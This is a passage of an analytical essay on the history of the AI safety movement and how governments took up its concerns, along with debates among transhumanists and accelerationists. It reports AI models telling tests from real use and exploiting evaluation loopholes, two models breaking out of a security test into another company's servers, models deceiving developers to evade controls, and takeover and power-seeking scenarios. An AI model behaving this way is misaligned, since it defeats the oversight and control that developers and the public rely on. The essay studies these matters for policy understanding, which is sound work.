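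Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

- One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in *Superintelligence*.
- Many AIs that training has accidentally led to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "bang".
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure until people permanently lose some of their influence, as in his "whimper".
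- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
- Someone misuses AI deliberately, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "something else". The classic takeover was no longer seen as the most likely scenario, and 69% of respondents said they now gave it a lower probability than when they entered the field. They may still have accepted the argument for it but come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

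Respondents also disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For the *Superintelligence* scenario, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The median respondent gave the three misaligned AI scenarios a combined 50%, so misalignment still dominated. The survey therefore shows that the community had become much less sure how misalignment would lead to disaster, and that it also took misuse and war seriously. It can't show whether people had changed how they ranked discrimination or surveillance against extinction, because every question assumed an existential catastrophe. Nobody ran the same survey in 2005, and the 69% figure depends on people remembering what they used to think.

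Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost all the scenarios except *Superintelligence* had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Since 2003, however, Hibbard had been describing AIs that serve their owners' greed and governments' military ambitions. By 2020, people at the main safety organisations had come to believe this idea too.

### Counting the papers

A review of published research gives a very different picture of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from influential work, and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed.

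The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that causes a classifier to fail. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", contained the work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering, as in aviation and nuclear power, and that nobody should treat it as mainly about extinction.

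The review is right that a large body of practical work exists, but it is unclear how much of it reflects a change in the safety community's priorities. Statisticians were studying outliers long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and a search for "robust" will find researchers continuing that work even if they have no connection to safety organizations such as MIRI. The review also leaves out most preprints and everything on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where many people who worry about extinction publish. It acknowledges these gaps. The search ended on 1 November 2023, so it also misses most of the research on today's language models.

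The leading companies' papers look more like a continuation of *Concrete Problems*. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. Most were about improving human feedback or working out what goes on inside a neural network. The researchers counted only work aimed at large-scale accidents or misuse, so they would not have included a paper on a hiring program that marks down women.

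## What changed when governments joined?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hardly any government had a policy on dangerous AI. A year later, more than two dozen had signed a declaration about it. Officials adopted much of the safety community's list of dangers, including AI escaping its developers' control. But they focused mostly on weapons and hacking, and several dropped discrimination from their lists.

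### One sentence and a summit

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't specify how AI might kill everyone, so people who feared engineered viruses could sign it with people who feared an AI pursuing the wrong goal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes it in support of the much stronger view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade will end in "an unprecedented catastrophe". Governments already plan for pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison probably made AI risk easier for ministers to take up than talk of the Singularity would have.

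That November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, but did not mention extinction. The summit also led to a series of scientific reports. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Declaration identified misuse, control and cybersecurity as risks at the "frontier" of AI, and recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

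Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, disputed that order in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health plan isn't "existential for him". Such a harm isn't existential by Bostrom's definition, and Harris was more or less objecting to that exclusion.

### Who went into government

Governments needed people who understood the newest models, and few civil servants did. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became Britain's AI Safety Institute. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay against the race to "God-like AI". In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its own new institute. Jason Matheny, once a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, advised the Biden White House on technology before taking over the RAND Corporation, a think tank.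 Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships that placed specialists in congressional offices.

Bengio also helped write the EU's code for general-purpose AI. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names him as one of three chairs who drafted its safety chapter with six vice-chairs. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, worked for a policy centre that had begun inside the Future of Humanity Institute. The California Legislature lists three groups as the source of SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. Nick Beckstead, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, co-founded one of them, the Secure AI Project.

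A few people from the mailing lists took part in the governments' work. Anders Sandberg, who argued with Yudkowsky in 1997 about whether anyone could defend a city against nanotechnology, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 report. The report also credits Kasirzadeh, the economist Daron Acemoglu and several well-known sceptics of superintelligence, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. Some critics draw a direct line from the extropians to the officials, but reviewing the report is not the same as deciding what it says.

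### Four official texts compared

The texts below have different purposes. The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, which held the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, hosts a copy of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. SB 53 is a binding state law, which AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Bengio's report summarises evidence and recommends no policies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) is an executive order that Donald Trump signed in June 2026.

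| Risk | EU code | SB 53 | Bengio and colleagues | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power concentration | As an example only | No | No section of its own | No |
| Discrimination | As an example only | No | Dropped since 2025 | No |
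| Labour | No, though "economic security" is an example | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" in the EU column means that every company that signs must assess the risk. The table omits one of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. "As an example only" means that companies should consider the risk when they list other dangers, but they have considerable freedom to leave it out.

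Governments took up the old fear of a machine with the wrong goals. The EU code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists "power-seeking" and "harmful resistance to goal modification", which restate Omohundro's drives, among the tendencies companies should look for, and self-improvement among the capabilities. California's law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. They have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Yudkowsky described that kind of behaviour in his argument with Hibbard, when almost nobody outside a few mailing lists was paying attention.

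California's definition of catastrophe is narrow, though. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars in damage. The slow accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes could never qualify. Nor could an enormous hack in which a gang steers the model by hand, because the cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than that bill.

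Discrimination dropped out because of how these documents defined their scope, which has little to do with how much discrimination matters. Under the EU code, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination has trouble meeting that test because even a hiring program from 2015 can mark down women. Bengio's team made a similar choice in 2026, when it narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The team hoped to complement a new United Nations panel that considers wider effects. Other laws cover some of the gap. The AI Act has separate rules for hiring software, and California has regulations against discrimination by automated hiring tools.

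That explanation doesn't work for power concentration. The coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe need very advanced AI, so they are clearly frontier risks. Davidson and Hadshar were in the writing group of the 2026 report, as was Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report has a section on human autonomy, which covers problems such as overreliance on AI and companion apps, but none on concentration of power, though India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions it in a foreword. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state legislature may have had no choice about that, but the exclusion leaves out the institution best placed to abuse such AI.

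### "Safety" becomes "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. This was a real change, because in 2023 the institute had listed effects on society among its priorities. The timing suggests that the government was taking American views into account. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance had told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

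But the institute kept working on the early community's main worry. That summer it launched a £15 million fund for research on preventing misalignment. It also supplied much of the secretariat for the 2026 report, which has a section on loss of control.

The Americans followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned their AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and wanted the centre to work on demonstrable risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bias was still a concern, but the worry was now mainly about chatbots with left-wing opinions. Wired had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners left out "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

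Researchers who study racism in AI see the same pattern well beyond governments. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) points out that the safety frameworks published by leading developers mostly cover the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. For each risk, the frameworks set a trigger that should stop a company from releasing a model without more safeguards. Most frameworks have no trigger for a model that treats Black users worse when they look for housing or work. Silva found two exceptions, at the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere.

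Silva also used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to about 1,300, and overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That low count is partly a result of the method, because the model had to put each paper in a single category and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would nearly always have counted as ethics. Still, people who work on misalignment and misuse rarely mention race in their papers, even in passing.

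### Why misuse suits governments

The safety community had published a report on misuse in 2018, but governments needed little persuading that misuse was a risk, because states have always had enemies, spies and criminals. Officials already believe that a hostile government might use AI to break into a power station, but they would need to hear a whole theory before they believed that a well-meaning company might build a machine that kills everyone.

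Agencies for dealing with misuse already exist, too. Trump's order assigns work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and to the agency that defends civilian networks. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. No department is responsible for misaligned superintelligence. Some agencies deal with bias, such as those that enforce equal-opportunity law, but they don't advise presidents on national security.

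Rules can also define the attackers that companies must guard against. Under the EU code, companies should protect their models from attackers outside government, and the glossary describes such an attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. Engineers can test a system against that description. Tests for hacking ability are also fairly concrete. Bengio's team cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

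Loss of control is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model may therefore pass a test without being safe.

This difference is easy to overstate, because testing whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon is also difficult. Making one takes more than knowledge, and testers cannot let anyone actually build it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards without having measured the danger, because they could not rule it out.

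Lawmakers who can't measure danger directly often count computing power instead. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. An AI chip from 2022 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about 12 days to reach the EU threshold and nearly four months to reach California's. Hibbard proposed a similar limit in 2003, and his number went out of date. The chairs of the EU code expect theirs to go out of date too. They wrote the chapter for between 5 and 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

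### Washington in 2026

In October 2023, the Biden White House issued an order whose eight guiding principles covered workers and civil rights as well as safety. It also required companies to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a model called Mythos that alarmed American and European officials. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the review that Trump set up in June closely resembles the one he abolished, except that companies can decline to take part.

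The new order is almost entirely about computer security. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a secret test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, and that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text rules out compulsory licences. A model that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen but was bad at hacking would not meet the order's definition, although the government's renamed AI centre does work on biological risks.

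The White House denied that it was overseeing models and dismissed the idea as "government overreach" in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

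The government handled codebreaking even more secretively. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. interstice (2026), who copied the article to LessWrong, was most struck by its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

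On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that weaknesses should be disclosed carefully but the research should not be slowed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

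This is close to the "relinquishment" of dangerous knowledge that Bill Joy called for in 2000, and Hibbard had predicted in 2005 that the US government would step in once AI became important. But the government stepped in out of concern about misuse. VandeHei describes a fear of foreign theft and doesn't mention the risk that a model might act on its own. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging the question, since it breaks codes and would presumably like to keep any new method to itself.

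Power concentration is a difficult subject to leave to states because rules about AI and tyranny, unlike rules about terrorists, would have to apply to governments themselves. Washington's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year is an example. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay hostile to the administration, recounts that in February Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its model for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control.

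### A warning in *Qiushi*

China's ruling party gave loss of control more prominence than the White House did. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), or "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The phrase is I. J. Good's and the worry is Yudkowsky's, though some Chinese readers take the wording more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website kept the passage in a shorter version eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

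In July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into another company's servers, a commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), used Bostrom's paperclip machine to explain the episode.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong survey of reactions, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The survey adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary from February, had gone further on that point and argued that it was better to "slow down a bit". Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for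 AI, but the Chinese record of their meeting gives little more detail.

Qing Yuan spends only a sentence or two on extinction. The same paragraph covers faked recordings of politicians, biased algorithms, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders too little time to think. The essay also complains that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the venture capital, by World Bank figures, and that poorer countries get little say in the rules. The early safety community hardly ever made this complaint. The essay objects to states that stretch "national security" to cover everything to do with AI, a criticism plainly aimed at American export controls. It recommends starting with cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

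### Preparing for failure

A third approach accepts that dangerous AI will spread and concentrates on making society better able to withstand it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

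Resilience includes stronger infrastructure, tools for spotting faked content, and institutions that can respond to threats nobody foresaw. The three critics themselves contributed to Bengio's 2026 report, which has a section on resilience on the grounds that other safeguards will sometimes fail. Even Trump's order includes some resilience measures, such as offering security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

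The attraction of better defences is that they still work when access controls fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal groups want to use AI against hospitals, access controls stop 95% of them, and each of the remaining 50 has a 10% chance of success. That would mean five successful attacks, or one if better defences cut the chance to 2%. If an equally capable model became available for anyone to download a few months later, the access controls would stop nobody. There would then be 100 successful attacks with the weaker defences and 20 with the better ones.

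The same arithmetic looks much worse if a single successful attack could end everything. With 50 attackers who each have a 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Sandberg and Yudkowsky had reached roughly this point in 1997, when they disagreed about whether defences could contain the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's priorities make good sense for hacking, fraud and probably most misuse, where people can fix the vulnerability and recover. Faster vaccines and better ventilation would help against an engineered pandemic, but governments would still want to restrict access to the instructions for making the pathogen. A stronger power grid would hardly help against a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky imagines.

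## Why did others with the same roots reach opposite conclusions?

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute began a public dialogue with Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build the kind of machine the institute feared. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with their shared beliefs that involuntary death is bad and the right technology could prevent it, that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course.

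Most extropians would have agreed with all of that. Yet some people with these beliefs now want to halt work on superintelligence, while others want to speed it up. So a techno-optimist background alone can't explain why the early safety community made the risk of a superintelligence with the wrong goals its top priority.

### More's alternative to precaution

Max More never shared Yudkowsky's alarm. After an Extropy Institute conference in 2004, he wrote *The Proactionary Principle*, which attacked the precautionary principle. In its stronger versions, the precautionary principle requires anyone who introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. More complained that this rule leads people to imagine the worst about new technology and to assume that nothing is lost by doing without it. He thought it would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

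More's Proactionary Principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Under the principle, decision-makers should count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, and restrict a technology only if the harm is both severe and reasonably likely. The revision that More (2005) posted to the extropians' list has ten components, including a devil's advocate and a set date for reconsidering each decision.

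The principle has conflicting implications for superintelligence. It ranks known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which makes extinction by AI a low priority. But it also ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones and human life above everything except other intelligent life, which makes extinction a high priority. More did not explain how to weigh these rankings against each other. He also wanted people to learn by acting, which they cannot do if a mistake kills everyone.

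In 2006 More warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone, and suggested industry standards, self-regulation and published report cards instead. He applied the same thinking to AI in a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity". The futurist David Wood, a fellow transhumanist, replied to it. Wood (2023) wrote in *The rise of AI* that More had listed eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, such as the AI being agentic, deceptive and uncontrollable, and multiplied their probabilities.

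Multiplying eight probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all eight hold is 0.4%. At 90% each, it is 43%. But the conditions are not independent, since a deceptive AI is harder to control. Wood mainly objected that there are several separate routes to disaster. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a total chance of about 34%.

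More replied in the comments that he had also been uneasy about the multiplication. He accepted Wood's approach for AI risks in general, but still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the specific claim that AI will kill everyone. He also denied wanting speed regardless of the risks. He wanted to hold developers liable under existing law, with insurance and product recalls, and to avoid a central department of AI, which he expected to behave like America's nuclear regulator. Liability works well when a driverless car hits someone, but much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and not at all for one that kills everyone.

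### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to make the Singularity famous. He argues that technological change is exponential, so the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" rather than 100 (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

Kurzweil took the dangers seriously. He proposed a narrower version of Bill Joy's idea, "fine-grained relinquishment", and wanted people to give up only particular dangerous applications. But he did not think this would work for AI. In a letter about the 2006 Singularity Summit, Hibbard quoted Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always find a way round the measures of a lesser one.

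Yudkowsky believed much the same and concluded that designers had to get the AI's values right beforehand. Kurzweil expected the problem to solve itself, because AI would be inside people's bodies and brains and would "reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard replied that some people's values have made other people miserable, and that this could get much worse if a few of them became radically more intelligent. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubted that the human part would matter for long, since a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race. Kurzweil's answer also depends on brain implants keeping pace with AI, which has so far improved much faster.

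### Goertzel and the AI Nanny

Goertzel is harder to classify. He recalls that in 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, and tried to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, he says, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language of Yudkowsky's own. This account comes from *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which Goertzel wrote 25 years later as an attack on Yudkowsky's book.

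Ben Goertzel worked with the Singularity Institute for years and enjoyed its Summits. But in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AI would probably end the human race. He thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, including that the AI's intelligence would take off suddenly and that its mind would be much like one picked at random from all possible minds. He did not accept them, but he agreed that the risks were significant.

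A year later he proposed something that would have horrified most extropians. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reasoned that nobody can stop technology advancing, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thought nobody knew how to build a reliably friendly superintelligence. So he suggested building a mildly superhuman AI to hold things steady in the meantime. This "AI Nanny" would have:

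- access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots
- orders to prevent any technology that threatened its work, and to help abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death
- strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything most people would oppose
- a duty to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel called himself a rebel who hates bosses and disliked the idea of an AI Nanny, but he compared it to government, which he considered offensive but necessary because of human nature. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

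The Nanny is a temporary version of Yudkowsky's Sysop, and it has the same problems. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making one safe would mean solving most of the problems of Friendly AI anyway. Goertzel thought building one safely was merely a very large engineering project. His reply to Omohundro was weak. He said the argument about AI drives was mainly evolutionary and would not apply to a machine without rivals, but Omohundro had derived the drives from rational planning, and the Nanny was supposed to be a rational planner with fixed goals. It would have to resist changes to those goals while listening to people who said it had misunderstood them. Goertzel admitted that this was a tough problem without a perfect solution, and asked whether the alternatives were any better.

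*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) looked for a course between throttling AI research and plunging recklessly into the unknown. By 2025 Goertzel was firmly in favor of building AI. He still conceded that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, in a passage that Clark posted to an extropian discussion group (*Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, 2025). But he called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination.

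### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name is a play on effective altruism. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

One of the movement's early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy. It treats life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly good ways of doing this, and concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process.

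The *Notes* also argue that planners lack the knowledge they need, because economies are chaotic, information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and planners work with crude models. They add that planners tend to suppress the variety a system needs to adapt. The *Notes* therefore favor letting markets discover what a new technology is good for. This is roughly the spontaneous order that More praised in 1996.

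The argument from physics is the weaker one, because what matter tends to do does not settle what anyone should want. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients. The argument about markets is better, but competition selects whatever survives, which may not be good for people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, warns of this danger.

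The *Notes* also depart from transhumanism. Extropians wanted to live for a very long time themselves, whereas e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some e/acc supporters might count it as success if machines replaced humanity and spread intelligence to the stars. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a similar outcome in 1999.

Some old extropians found e/acc familiar. Giulio Prisco, who once defended uploading against Dale Carrico, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him feelings like those he had when he discovered extropy in the 1990s. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the critic Émile Torres put e/acc about an inch from effective altruism on an imaginary map five feet wide, with AI ethics three feet from both. That is a fair comparison of e/acc's and effective altruism's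 hopes for the far future, but a poor guide to what they want governments to do next year.

### An argument among old friends

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More met online to argue about AI. Vita-More called them "four longtime friends with different views" in her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025). Of the two useful accounts of the event, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer in the "hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is more detailed, but it is unsigned and reads like an automated summary, so its quotations should be treated with some caution.

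Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence as a "black box", a system whose makers don't understand how it works, everyone will die. When More asked whether this applied only to today's language models, Yudkowsky said it applied to any black box. He added that he had become pessimistic even about more transparent designs after watching how people handled the technology.

More answered that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, and that AI might prevent it. He feared that only an authoritarian world regime could stop AI. He found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories, but did not see why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to people, would treat them much as an AI with one such goal would.

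Sandberg took a position between them. He defended the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, which stacks imperfect safeguards so that one layer covers the holes in another. Five independent layers that each stop 90% of failures would let through one in 100,000. But a clever adversary looks for the place where the holes line up, and Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail. He thought that nuclear weapons need centralized control, that decentralized defenders can cope with computer viruses, and that AI might be somewhere in between. He also considered AI helping malicious people a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence.

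Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the machines' preferences as well as their own. She told the others that "we're not aligned" even though "we've known each other for decades."

When she asked about countries that break an agreement, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which the United States and China bomb North Korean data centres with conventional weapons. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a war. Sandberg thought that treaties have more force than people expect, but that AI would be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

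They still agreed on a good deal, and Yudkowsky said they differed in their predictions, not their values. He had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people altering one member of the group and watching what happened. This suited Sandberg, who has long favoured copying brains into computers. It is also close to what den Otter wanted in 1999, when Yudkowsky thought uploading would come too late. Mindplex describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about enhancement, but mainly about merging with AI, so the two accounts may be compatible.

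### The beliefs that divide them

The two sides disagree mostly about how likely misalignment is. *Book Review*, a LessWrong piece about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that they limit their claim to an AI built with something like current methods under present conditions. The reviewer agrees with the claim if "probably" is added. Goertzel and More think that people will shape the AI's character as they build it and that different projects will get different results.

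The harm from delay matters too. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* many readers associate with e/acc, wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end death, that about 55 million people die each year until it arrives, and that only the 8.2 billion people now alive count. The table shows how low a ten-year pause would have to bring the risk for as many of them to survive as without the pause.

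| Risk of extinction if developers go ahead now | Risk after ten years that would justify the wait |
|---|---|
| 2% | None is low enough |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 46% |

Two people who care equally about ageing can still disagree about delaying advanced AI because they estimate its risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should refuse to wait ten years, while someone who puts it at 50% needs only a small improvement in safety to justify the wait. The answer also depends on whether future generations count. If only people now alive count, reducing a 10% risk by one percentage point is worth about 20 months of delay. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which includes future generations, values a one-point reduction at ten million years of delay. Even so, he thinks never building such an AI would be tragic and regrets having concentrated only on the risks, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*,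 a commentary on one of his interviews.

Trust in trial and error depends on whether people survive the errors. Those who expect gradual progress, as Hanson did, have reason to expect many chances to correct mistakes. More also has a political reason to favor trial and error, since he expects regulators to do harm. But politics doesn't fully predict people's conclusions about AI risk. Yudkowsky started out as a libertarian and now supports a worldwide halt, and Goertzel distrusts authority but proposed an AI that would oversee the planet.

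### From the Summits to DeepMind and OpenAI

The two camps continued to speak at the same events and share funders. Kurzweil, Thiel, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, and so did Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who wanted to stop much of what the others hoped for. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. That year, they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke at the 2012 Summit.

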